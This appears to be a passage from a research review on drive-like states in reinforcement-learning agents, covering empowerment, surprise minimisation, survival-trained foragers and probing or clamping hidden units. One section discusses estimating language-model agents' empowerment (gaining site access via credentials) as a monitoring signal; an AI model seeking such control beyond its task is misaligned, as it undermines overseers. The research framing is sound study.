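*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the action choices that achieve the maximum in the formula differ from those an agent makes when it seeks empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise treats the maximizing choices as a device for scoring a state. An agent therefore needs a separate policy to reach high-scoring states.

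### Agents that seek empowerment

For most of its history, empowerment required too much computation to use outside small worlds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from the number of distinguishable skills an agent can perform from a given state. One policy learns the skills, and another learns to reach states where many of them are available. In a simple physical simulation, a four-legged "ant" moved to the middle of its arena, away from the walls. When only the position of a ball counted as an outcome, the ant went and stood by the ball.

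The team's hardest test was a fast version of Crafter, a survival game similar to *Minecraft*. The agent gathered wood and saplings, made a crafting table and tools, and fought or dodged zombies. It completed 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per attempt, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used no reward from the game. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

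The gathering is not very surprising, because Ji's team counted only changes in the agent's inventory as outcomes, and an agent rewarded for control over its possessions will naturally acquire some. They left out health and hunger because rewarding control over these would include rewarding the agent's ability to make its own health worse. The survival skills are therefore better evidence that empowerment can lead to other drive-like behaviour. The agent had to stay alive to control anything, so survival was a means to an end, as it was for the curious Mario agent.

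### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

An agent can have high empowerment without being rewarded for it, so researchers can also use empowerment as a measurement. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used only text records of what agents saw and did to estimate how much the agents' actual choices determined what happened later. This estimate is lower than the full capacity, which assumes the best possible choices. They tested older models, such as GPT-4o, on simulated websites. In three of four types of site, agents with higher empowerment also earned more task reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship.

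In one test, agents had to find a username and password on a web page and log in before they could manage an online shop. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error, but the difference is clear. The measure identified when an agent gained access to more of the site, although no one had labelled that moment.

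That makes it a possible way to monitor agents, but it is weak evidence about their motives, because these agents needed to log in to do their jobs. An agent's mistakes can also raise the estimate. On a copy of Reddit, one Qwen model strayed to outside websites in about 40 per cent of its attempts, which raised its score even though it did badly at the task. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands, and the variety of error messages they got back counted as influence. The 2025 work on empowering humans measures the user's empowerment instead of the agent's, which avoids giving the agent a drive for control.

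### Rewarding the absence of surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built in almost the opposite of curiosity. Their agent keeps a statistical model, p, of the states it has met so far in the current episode. The reward for each new state is the logarithm of the probability that p gives it:

reward = log p(new state)

A surprise-minimising agent gets the most reward in familiar states, so in a quiet world it could do nothing. Berseth's team therefore chose worlds that become disordered by themselves, such as *Tetris*, where the board fills up unless the player keeps clearing it. The agent learned to play almost perfectly without any reward from the game, while curious agents got worse as training went on because they made ever more varied piles of blocks. When the team put a simulated humanoid near the edge of a cliff, the surprise-minimising agent learned to brace itself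 and the curious agents learned to jump off. In *Mario*, curiosity led the agent to avoid dying because dying was repetitive, so whether curiosity encourages self-preservation evidently depends on the world.

The two rewards can also work together. In a maze with enemies, the surprise-minimising agent did not explore enough to find the safe room. With an added novelty bonus, it learned to search for the doors, which increased surprise at first but reduced it later. The combination works because the novelty bonus compares a state with all those seen in training, while SMiRL compares it only with those in the current episode.

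SMiRL comes closer than curiosity to regulating a need. Its policy takes the parameters of p as input, so the trained agent would have a running record of what is normal even without the reward. When Berseth's team filled that record beforehand with *Tetris* boards they had chosen, the agent built towards the same patterns, rather as if they had changed its setpoint. But the record starts afresh with each episode, so it cannot carry anything from one task to the next.

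### Why rewarding the wrong thing can work better

All these bonuses reward something other than what the designer ultimately wants. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) examined when that is a good idea. They separated fitness, the true measure of success, from reward, the signal an agent learns from. Their optimal reward problem is to find the reward that leads a given learner to the highest average fitness over its lifetime in a given set of environments, and this reward may differ from fitness.

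In their Hungry-Thirsty experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating removed hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one point of fitness. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after drinking it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best was:

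| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Since the agent was nearly always hungry, the important difference is in the top row, where the best reward penalized thirst by 0.04 even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-only reward also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because with some other rewards, agents spent far more time free of thirst but didn't eat often enough.

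The penalty helped because the agent started with almost no knowledge and had limited time to learn. Rewarding fitness gave it no credit for drinking until it had walked to the food and eaten, while a small penalty for thirst gave it useful feedback immediately. With unlimited experience, the learning algorithm would find the best policy for whatever reward it received, so rewarding fitness should eventually work too, but that would take longer than the agent's one lifetime.

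A companion experiment did the same for exploration. In one version, food appeared inside closed boxes only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than ordinary hunger, so agents opened boxes for 10,000 steps without any fitness benefit and were ready when the food arrived. Later researchers used learning to find the reward function instead of trying every option. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), a learned reward led agents to try two uncertain objects in turn, then keep returning to the better one.

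The Hungry-Thirsty result partly answers the question that Keramati and Gutkin left to evolution. A search for reward functions that increased fitness produced a thirst drive that no one had specified. But Singh's team had let the reward depend on thirst, and the search put the drive in the reward rather than in the trained policy. The agents also kept learning from that reward throughout their lives, so the experiment does not show whether they would still have gone to the water if the reward had been removed.

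### What remains when the bonus stops

Pathak's and Burda's agents, like most trained agents, can act without their reward once training ends. An agent that still explores does not necessarily contain a measure of novelty. It may go down corridors simply because doing so used to earn a reward.

Pathak's team tested this by training an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with a curiosity bonus as its only reward, then running it on two new levels without the bonus or any further learning. The table compares the average distance it covered with the averages for two alternatives that kept the bonus on.

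| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only, then no bonus or learning | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1, then more curiosity training on the new level | 466 | 97 |
| The new level only, with curiosity | 400 | 12 |

On Level 3, the exploratory behaviour clearly continued after the bonus was removed. It didn't continue on Level 2, probably because that level is set at night and looks quite different from the other two. More training with curiosity fixed the problem on Level 2 but made the agent worse on Level 3, where it reached a point it couldn't get past. The bonus fell almost to zero, and further updates gradually degraded the policy. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

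The behaviour persisted and carried over to a new level, but it is doubtful that a drive for novelty caused it. Exploring in this game largely means running and jumping to the right, and the agent may only have learned to do that well. A better test would turn the bonus off and put the trained agent in a place it had already explored during that episode, and in one it hadn't. If the agent tracked novelty internally, it should leave the explored place sooner. Its recurrent memory could have stored where it had been, but the experiment did not examine that memory.

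Continued training on the task usually removes exploration that no longer brings any reward. Designers often want this because a permanent exploration bonus can bias the final policy away from the best one, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns. In a small four-room world, *Position* (2024) found that an agent with a very large bonus practically ignored the task reward until the bonus had decayed, after which its behaviour became less varied.

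A model trained without a novelty bonus can also learn to explore from one trained with it. Punjwani and Goldblum train an "explorer" model with a novelty bonus and keep at most 500 of its correct answers per round. They train a separate "student" model to imitate those answers, then train it further with a reward for correctness alone. For the same training time, the student solved more problems than a model with ordinary training, and its correct solutions were more diverse. The student evidently learned a wider range of methods, but this doesn't require a drive to seek novelty.

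A novelty signal can also stay active after training. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) computes one while a language model is writing, from the error of a small network that predicts the model's internal activity, and uses it to shift the choice of the next word. This signal responds to novelty as it arises, but it is part of the procedure that selects words. Setting its strength to zero would return the model to its ordinary choices.

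## What agents trained to stay alive learn to do

An agent that has to stay alive has good reason to save, whether or not anything inside it works like a drive. Suppose that at each step its store of food rises by one unit with probability 0.6 or falls by one with probability 0.4, and that the agent dies when the store is empty. The store grows on average, but a run of bad luck early on can still kill the agent. Let r be the chance of ever running out when the agent starts with one unit. Either the first step empties the store, or the store rises to two units and then has to fall by one unit twice:

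r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and 2/3 is the right one because the store tends to grow. To run out from k units, the store has to fall by one unit k times, so the chance of ever running out is (2/3)^k. This is a case of the gambler's ruin problem, and the general formula in *Amplifiers for the Moran Process* (2015) gives the same answer if the store has no upper limit.

| Units in store | Chance of ever running out | Reduction from one more unit |
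|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 22 points |
| 5 | 13% | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 0.03% | 0.01 points |

A buffer therefore helps the agent survive, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. If gains are no more likely than losses, a buffer only delays running out, which is certain to happen eventually, as *Gambler ruin random walks and brownian motions in reserves modeling* (2021) shows for financial reserves. At even odds, an agent with one unit has a 92 per cent chance of running out within 100 steps, and an agent with ten units has a 32 per cent chance. Over 1,000 steps, the chance for the agent with ten units rises to 75 per cent, so an agent needs a larger buffer for longer episodes.

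Large energy reserves can also be dangerous. According to *Evidence of the Trade-Off between Starvation and Predation Risks in Ducks*, birds often keep their body reserves below the maximum, and biologists generally attribute this to the greater risk heavy birds face from predators. *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality* models an animal whose risk of starving falls as it gets fatter while its risks from predators and obesity rise. Survival alone can thus favour storing energy up to a certain level and then stopping, which looks a lot like having a setpoint. But a program with the single rule "eat if food is below 7" would do the same, so the behaviour is weak evidence about what produces it.

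### ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of such agents. The researchers built a simulation called ForageWorld by modifying Craftax, an existing survival game. The agent lives on a grid of 96 × 96 cells and sees only the 9 × 11 cells around it. It eats cows, which appear at fixed points, wander, and become scarce where the agent has eaten them. Lakes never run dry. Predators appear near the food and chase the agent when they can see it.

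The agent has to maintain its levels of health, food, drink and energy. Only sleep restores energy. The agent can sleep only when its energy is below half, and it can't move while asleep. Starvation and extreme thirst reduce health, and the agent dies when its health reaches zero. Each episode takes place in a new arena and can last up to 100,000 steps, though even good agents usually die sooner.

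ForageWorld has a long horizon in the sense that its episodes are long, but it trains agents to give little weight to distant rewards. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.004 per cent of its value.

The reward at each step is

reward = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

Each sign is +1 above 5, −1 below 5 and 0 at exactly 5, which is half the maximum. Simmons-Edler's team describe this as giving a positive reward only when all four levels are above half. The printed formula is more lenient:

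| Levels below half | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −0.3 |

An agent that is always thirsty but otherwise fine still earns 60 per cent of the maximum reward, so it can neglect one need while it deals with another and still keep most of its reward. It would earn more by dying if three of its levels were below half with no prospect of recovery.

This formula also gives more reward when levels are above half, whereas a pure survival reward would be the same for every step the agent is alive. The designers therefore put part of the need into the reward, much as Keramati and Gutkin did. But the formula gives no more reward for a food level of 9 than for a level of 6, so if the agent eats past 6, it must have learned that a fuller store delays the next shortage.

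### How the foragers behave

Simmons-Edler's team trained a recurrent network for 3 billion steps. The network carries an internal state of 512 numbers from one step to the next. After training, the team froze its weights and studied its behaviour in arenas that were not used in training.

Early in training, agents stayed near their starting point for long periods, a strategy the team calls "fishing". After about 20,000 training iterations, a little under halfway through, the behaviour changed abruptly. Agents travelled much further, traded off food against water more strategically and made far more tools, and they gradually got better at dealing with predators. The reward formula does not include tools or travel, so the change might reflect a more general motivation. However, the published settings also schedule pruning, which removes most of the network's connections, at step 20,000. If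 that refers to the same iterations, pruning might have contributed to the change, although pruned and unpruned agents ended up with similar performance.

In a new arena, a trained agent makes widening loops out from its starting point, each in a new direction, until it has seen most of the area. It then mostly travels directly between places where it has found food. In a later article on the same experiments, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) say they did not expect this, because the agent had no incentive to explore beyond what survival required. Pathak's *Mario* agent, by contrast, was rewarded for novelty and learned to survive. An observer could not easily tell from behaviour alone which of the two drives the designer had built in.

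Trained agents ate about once every 95 steps, drank about once every 29 and slept for 26 per cent of the time. These averages are weak evidence of animal-like appetites, because any agent that keeps its food level steady has to eat as fast as it uses food up, and an agent that ate by a timer could have the same average. There is stronger evidence in the agent's movements. Its food level was one of the best predictors of when it would switch between short, medium and long movements, so its behaviour was at least correlated with its needs.

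The team also examined 7,978 decisions by five agents about which food patch to return to. They used a logistic model to estimate how much each feature of a patch raised or lowered the chance that an agent would choose it. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and these two features mattered much more than the rest. They mildly avoided patches where they had met predators or had already eaten a lot, and slightly preferred patches where their estimate of their own position had been poor. Whether they had drunk near a patch made no detectable difference. The paper's text reports a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer, but the printed coefficient is negative.

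These are sensible choices, and they require memory. Agents without a recurrent state got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. But the model leaves out how hungry or thirsty the agent was when it chose. The 2026 article describes agents picking better patches "when hungry". The analysis can't establish this because it never compares hungry agents with well-fed ones. If thirst acts as a drive, a thirsty agent should give more weight to nearby water than one that has just drunk. Water showed no effect on average across all decisions, but that average could hide this difference.

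### A memory that the designers had to ask for

Simmons-Edler's team also used linear probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity out of a network's internal activity. From the recurrent state at a single moment, a probe could estimate the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. The team interprets the estimates of future positions as a sign of planning, but they would also be possible if fixed habits of movement made the agent's path predictable.

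This worked only because the network was trained to predict its position relative to its starting point as well as to earn reward. When the team removed the prediction objective, the probes did no better than chance, and performance dropped in large arenas but not in small ones.

This matters for learned drives because training may not produce an internal state, even when that state would help an agent survive. Knowing its position would evidently have helped the agent in large arenas, yet after 3 billion steps of training on the survival reward, a linear probe could not find a record of it in the network. The network may have stored something in a form that such a probe cannot read, especially since agents without the extra objective moved in much the same way.

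The network had to remember its position, but its input at every step included the current levels of health, food, drink and energy. It therefore had even less need to develop its own record of hunger.

Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, tested what this display contributes. Their agents foraged in a three-dimensional world built with the engine of the video game *Doom*. An agent's satiety was capped at 100 and fell steadily, and the agent died when it reached 0. Some objects raised satiety by up to 50 points, and others lowered it by up to 25. The reward at each moment was the agent's current satiety.

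Agents that received their satiety as an input lived longest in all four versions of the task. They were no better at telling food from poison, and their advantage came partly from pausing in front of food when they were nearly full, so that they wasted less by eating past the satiety cap. In effect, they stored food by leaving it uneaten. Recurrent agents without this input could still estimate their satiety from memory. The comparison shows that access to satiety changes what agents learn in training. Because each kind of agent trained separately, it does not show how an already trained agent would behave if its satiety were altered.

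### Sixty thousand agents and no reward

A designer can also leave out the reward and let natural selection shape the agents' behavior. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated populations of over 60,000 agents on grids of up to about a million cells. Each agent had a small neural network that did not learn during the agent's life. An agent that had collected enough resources could produce a child with a slightly altered copy of its network. Networks whose agents survived and reproduced became more common.

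The agents needed water, energy and "biomass". Every agent had to contain some biomass and collect extra to reproduce. Acting used up water and energy, and running out of a critical resource quickly destroyed an agent's health. When an agent died, it dropped whatever it was carrying.

In a world with sea on one side and a beach on the other, agents that wandered inland usually died of thirst, and their biomass piled up where living agents couldn't safely reach it. Some populations then evolved a behavior that Bejjani's team calls mining, in which agents travel inland to eat the biomass and then return to the water. Mining appeared in 17 of 20 runs when agents had a compass (all 12 on the three largest maps and 5 of 8 on the two smallest) and in 1 of 20 when they didn't. The population died out in 4 of the 20 runs with a compass and 16 of the 20 without.

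World size itself affected whether mining evolved. The team compared 4 large worlds with 64 small ones with the same total area and number of starting agents. Mining evolved in every large world but did not evolve reliably in the small ones, many of which went extinct. The absence of a behaviour in a small simulation is therefore poor evidence that the same pressures would not produce it in a larger one.

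Agents that could see also became more accurate predators. On a medium-sized ocean map, they used 1.5 per cent of their actions to attack and killed about 0.75 agents per attack. Blind agents attacked three times as often but killed about 0.38 per attack. A killer could eat what its victim was carrying, so attacking may have been another way to get resources. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because the blind agents formed clusters.

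These results show that long foraging trips and killing can arise without anyone rewarding them, but they are much less informative about drives. Each agent had sensors for its own health and stores, so evolution could have linked eating to need. But the stomach had a fixed capacity, and eating at every opportunity might have worked about as well. The sighted agents on that ocean map spent 53 per cent of their actions eating. Bejjani's team measured average rates of eating but did not report whether an agent with a full stomach ate less.

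The networks also had no memory. Their output depended only on their current sensor readings, so no activity inside a network could outlast the cue that caused it. A mining trip lasted many steps because the agent's stores and position, which are states of its body and the world, carried over from one step to the next.

### Paying attention to the most pressing need

An agent can't monitor everything equally well, so a state that tracks its most urgent need could be useful. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. Their agent had to survive for 60 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food and water. It received unreliable readings of its hunger, thirst and suffocation. Suffocation developed while the agent stood in water but could not kill it. A fourth reading, which carried no information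 about any need, served as a control.

The agent had a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among the four readings. One version divided it evenly, so each reading was correct 65 per cent of the time. The attentive version read the need it estimated to be most pressing with 90 per cent accuracy, which left the others at about 57 per cent. Across 11 layouts, with 32 sets of 100 trials on each, the attentive version survived 41.4 per cent of trials and the version that divided accuracy evenly survived 19.9 per cent. Even a planner given the true rules of the world survived only about 66 per cent.

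In a control test, an agent that sharpened the signal for its least pressing need did worse than one that treated its needs equally, so an uneven split doesn't help by itself. The benefit fell by about half when the sharper signal was kept from the part of the agent that plans. On easy layouts, where hunger dominated, an agent that always attended to hunger did as well as one that switched between needs. But when food and water took turns as the main problem, the switching agent survived 23.5 percentage points more often.

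A state that registers the most urgent need and affects both perception and planning could double survival in a small, harsh world, so training for survival could favor such a state. But Grimbly's team wrote the attention rule by hand. The agent learned what its readings meant, but it did not learn to attend to its needs. It also used active inference instead of training on reward. In active inference, an agent acts to make its observations match the ones it is set to prefer, and the designers set this agent to prefer a well-supplied body. Grimbly and colleagues leave open whether an agent that learned where to direct its attention would arrive at the same rule.

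### The behaviour against the four criteria

These agents easily meet the first criterion for a drive-like state, but mostly because their designers gave them a simulated body that tracks the shortage, as with the homeostatic agents. In most of these worlds, the network also receives the size of the shortage as an input. ForageWorld's agents seem to use this input, since their movements vary with their food level. However, this is only a correlation, and food level also varies with how recently the agent found cows.

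An experimenter could test the second criterion in ForageWorld by giving a trained agent with a full food store a false food reading of 2 and changing nothing else. If the agent only looked for cows, the effect would be narrower than that of hunger in a mouse. The effect would be much closer to hunger if the agent also took more risks with predators and put off sleep. Simmons-Edler's team did not report such a test. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) interfered with the memory, senses or energy-sensitive mechanisms of trained foragers in a much smaller world with 40-step episodes. This changed the agents' behaviour, their internal activity or both. However, Hayes had built the energy-sensitive mechanisms into the agents, so the experiment does not show that training produced them.

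A ForageWorld agent may keep seeking food for thousands of steps, but like Dulberg's agents, it gets a fresh reading of its needs at each step. Simmons-Edler's team did not report hiding these readings to test whether the recurrent state could maintain the need without them. The agents' skills transfer to new arenas, but every new arena has the same needs and dangers, so this does not show that the agents carry a need from one task to another.

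The biggest gap is that none of these studies tested the fourth criterion, whether need-driven behaviour continues where the needs no longer matter. A good test would keep the food level moving up and down, make low levels harmless and reward the agent for something unrelated, such as reaching a marked cell. An agent with a drive should still break off to eat more often when its food reading is 2 than when it is 8. Stopping the level from falling would be a poor test, because even an agent with a real drive would see a full store and have no reason to eat.

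A planner would also eat more at low readings until it had experienced enough harmless shortages, either in further training or, if its memory allows, within an episode. If the agent still ate more at low readings after that, planning would be a much less convincing explanation. Habit could still explain the behavior, and blocking the agent's usual route to food would help rule that out. The closest existing result is probably from a different game, in which agents kept collecting shields after the danger had gone.

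*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from September 2026, proposes a world of predators and prey in which low energy makes an agent's actions weaker or less predictable. Eating would restore energy but earn no direct reward. Because an agent might chase prey for reasons unrelated to its energy, the designers would switch off the effects of low energy and see what changes. To test for a lasting drive, they would have to do this in an agent that had already learned to live with those effects, since one trained without them from the start would never have needed to keep its energy up.

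## Looking for need states inside trained networks

A forager that eats when its food level is low might be following a drive, a plan or a habit, and its behaviour alone rarely shows which. Researchers can investigate this more easily in artificial agents than biologists can in animals, because they can record every unit in the network at every step and change any of them. They can look for a state that tracks a need, alter it and see what the agent does, much as Chen's team did when they used light to alter the activity of hunger neurons.

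### From recording to intervention

The method starts with a recording. The experimenter runs a trained agent for many episodes and saves the activity of its units at each step, together with the quantity of interest, such as the true food level. The next step is to fit a linear probe, which multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results:

estimated food level = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

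Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activities. The experimenter fits the weights w and the constant b to give the best estimates, then checks the estimates on new episodes.

Even an accurate probe can mislead, so the third step is to compare it with controls. A probe that reads only the agent's raw input shows how much of the accuracy depends on the network. A probe fitted to shuffled labels shows what accuracy chance would give. If hunger rises steadily, elapsed time may predict it just as well, so the "hunger" probe may be detecting elapsed time instead.

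The last step is to intervene on the network, either by holding some units at a fixed value (clamping) or by adding the probe's weights to the network's activity (steering). Any large disturbance can change behaviour, so this step also needs a control, usually a random change of the same size.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether an agent plans when it plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Probes used the activity associated with each square of the board to predict whether the agent would later step onto that square, and from which direction. They did far better than probes given the board itself.

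The team then made 200 levels, each with a short and a long route to the boxes, and edited the network's activity to favour the long one. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer the team edited, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random edits. In a similar experiment on routes for the boxes, the intended edit to the first layer worked in 56 per cent of cases, but random edits worked in 32 per cent, so the 56 per cent figure alone would overstate the edit's effect.

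### When the resource level is already an input

Most foraging agents receive their own food or energy level as an input, so being able to decode that level from their hidden activations is weak evidence of a need state. Hidden activations usually carry some trace of an input, whether or not the network uses it.

The small foraging world in Hayes illustrates this. The agent receives seven numbers at each step, one of which is its energy. Hayes scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random low-energy moment above a random moment when energy is not low, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe for low energy scored 1 when applied to the agent's inputs and 0.952 when applied to the network's internal activity. Hayes then removed the explicit energy variables from the internal data, and the probe still scored 0.927. But the agents had still received the energy reading, so the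 remaining activity could have reflected it.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also showed their agents the level of every need, so decoding hunger from a ForageWorld network would have the same weakness. Language-model agents are often shown their needs even more plainly. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) puts the starting and remaining budgets in the text that the agent reads. A probe that recovered the budget from such a model would mostly show that the model had read the text.

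### An agent that had to remember its hunger

In *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification*, Cho, Lee and Yoon (2021) trained an agent that isn't shown its own hunger and sickness levels. At each step it meets a predator, prey, rotten food or nothing, each represented by an image of a handwritten digit, and it can stay, run or eat. Both levels range from 0 to 1. Neither can kill the agent at 0.7 or below, but either kills it at 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it survives.

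| Action | Hunger | Sickness |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Run | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Eat prey | Back to 0 | +0.05 |
| Eat rotten food | Back to 0 | +0.25 |

The best action depends on both hunger and sickness. Running helps the agent escape a predator, for example, but staying may be better if sickness is already high. The agent sees its hunger and sickness levels only at the first step, so it has to keep track of them itself after that. If it starts with a hunger of 0.30, runs once and stays once, its hunger rises to 0.50. If it then eats prey, its hunger drops to 0, whatever the level was before.

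Cho's team compared three versions of the agent. One that received its true hunger and sickness levels at every step survived for about 40 steps on average, and one that never received them survived for fewer than 20. The third received them only at the first step but had a recurrent part to carry information forward, and by the end of training it did nearly as well as the first. Over 200 test episodes, the recurrent part's two outputs correlated on average at 0.977 with true hunger and 0.945 with true sickness, although nothing in the training rewarded accurate estimates.

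This is good evidence that training for survival can teach a network to track a need by itself, and that the record can outlast the reading that started it. The agent must also have used the record, because those two numbers were the only way the past could affect its choice of action, and the version without them died much sooner. But Cho and colleagues did not set the numbers to false values, so the experiment does not show how many kinds of behaviour depended on them.

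The design also made the result much easier to obtain. The recurrent part could output only two numbers, each between 0 and 1, the same form as the hunger and sickness levels. At the first step, the true levels went into the same two slots, so the part of the network that chose actions learned what the slots meant from real values, and the recurrent part only had to learn how to update them. The network did not have to learn that hunger was useful to represent, or which of hundreds of unlabelled units to use for it.

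### Why training may not produce a record

A larger network has no slot reserved for this record and may never form one. For example, probes found no record of position in ForageWorld's network until its designers trained it to predict its position. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) examines this problem using tasks in which each symbol in a sequence updates a hidden state. In the simplest task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent sees every symbol but chooses only about half of them, and the rest are random. It earns a reward of 1 if the final count of 1s is even.

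The networks could track these states, and did when Allchin trained them directly on the right answers, but they often did not when trained with reward alone. Allchin generated 153 new tasks and sorted them by whether any symbol could merge two different states into one, as a meal does when it returns every hunger level to zero. The agents failed to learn the state in 86 of the 103 tasks without such a symbol and in 20 of the 50 tasks with one. Most of the agents that failed also earned poor reward, but 2 of the 106 still earned at least 85 per cent of the best possible reward.

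Allchin's tentative explanation is that random events hide the effects of early choices. In the odd-or-even task, one later random symbol makes both outcomes equally likely unless the agent responds to it. An agent that doesn't respond can affect the result from ten steps before the end only if it produces all ten remaining symbols, which happens about 0.1 per cent of the time. It therefore gets almost no useful feedback about early choices until it starts tracking the count. Long episodes with a single final reward should make this worse.

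By this standard, hunger in Cho's world is a favourable case, because the agent can forget everything that happened before its last meal. A running balance that nothing resets, such as a fixed budget, may be harder to learn. Allchin's agents learned one such balance, but they had an action that left it unchanged.

### States that a probe can read but the agent may not use

A network can also hold a record that has no effect on its behavior. Sokoloski and colleagues reported an apparent example. Their training method gave each agent a policy and a value estimate, which predicts the agent's future reward, and both drew on the same internal activity. In recurrent agents that received no satiety reading, true satiety still predicted the value estimate, so the network must have held some information about satiety. Yet these agents wasted more food by eating past the satiety cap than agents with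 no memory.

One explanation is that the value estimate depended on satiety, because satiety was the reward, but the policy did not. But recurrent agents also found food more successfully, so they were probably fuller on average, and a fuller agent wastes more food even if it follows the same eating rule. Their estimate of satiety may also have been too rough to predict when the next meal would be wasted. Altering that estimate inside a trained agent would have helped separate these explanations, but Sokoloski's team did not do this.

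Allchin made such a change in a task where the agent had to steer the sequence so that it ended in 101. A probe could read the hidden state well. Allchin edited the activity to represent a different state and checked whether the agent switched to the action that suited that state. Across five training runs, the agent switched in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 per cent after random edits. In two of the runs, the intended edit worked no better than a random one. Agents with the same design, trained on the same task, can therefore differ in whether they act on a state that a probe can read. In those two runs, though, the network might have relied on another copy of the state that the edit missed.

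Hayes's foragers may be another case of a decodable state with little use. Low energy was one of the easiest things to decode from these networks, though it was among the least important for the task. Replacing the energy reading with a neutral value lowered the rate of full success (eating all three resources safely and without many wasted attempts) by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Switching off the built-in mechanism that adjusts the network to its energy level lowered it by 3.8 points, and disabling the sensor that detects food underfoot lowered it by 37 points.

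The drop in performance may be small partly because an episode lasts at most 40 steps, and an agent that eats as fast as it can will usually do well regardless of its energy. Success rates could also fail to reflect changes in how the agent moves or which risks it takes. Hayes adds that damage can make a network easier for probes to decode, because an agent that fails in the same way every time is very predictable.

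### Making a fed forager act hungry

Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, came much closer to the experiment on hunger neurons. They simulated 300 foragers moving among 400 patches of food that grew back. Each forager was controlled by a recurrent network with 40 hidden units, which received as input the forager's own food store and what the forager could sense ahead, including other foragers.

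After training, the team removed all the food. The foragers gathered in groups, probably because seeing another forager had often meant food was nearby. The team then repeated the test with every forager's store fixed at a chosen level. Foragers with smaller stores gathered more quickly and more closely. Because the level stayed fixed throughout each run, recent meals could not explain the difference.

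To find out what inside the network was responsible, Chaturvedi's team watched a single forager at four store levels. Most units hardly responded to the level, but units 30 and 34 shifted steadily as it fell. The team then placed a second, stationary forager 50 units of distance ahead and clamped those two units at their values for a store level of 10. The actual store, which the network still received as an input, was between 20 and 35. The table shows how many steps the first forager took to reach the second.

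| Actual store | Units left free | Units clamped to "low store" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,411 | 86 |
| 25 | 3,192 | 507 |
| 30 | 8,476 | 627 |
| 35 | Not within 10,000 | 709 |

Clamping two of the 40 units could make a well-supplied forager act much more like a hungry one, even though its input still showed the true level of its store. This is better evidence that a need state affects behaviour than a probe could give. The clamped forager still took longer to approach when its real store was larger, so the input must also have affected its behaviour without going through those two units.

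One reason for caution is that Chaturvedi and colleagues did not report clamping two unrelated units for comparison. They also note that the size of the effect varied between training runs. They tested only one behaviour, whereas hunger in a mouse changes many. Finally, the foragers learned by an evolution strategy, which samples many versions of the network and moves toward those that end up with the most food, rather than by ordinary reinforcement learning.

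The experiment does not meet the fourth criterion either. Although approaching a neighbour no longer earned anything, the forager had no way to detect that the food was gone, so looking for it near a neighbour was still sensible.

### Signals of need in language models

Researchers have used the same tools on language models, which have far more units. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used linear probes to estimate how far a model had got through its reasoning. The estimates were less accurate for longer reasoning, and they may partly reflect how many words the model had already written, so tests for progress need to control for elapsed time.

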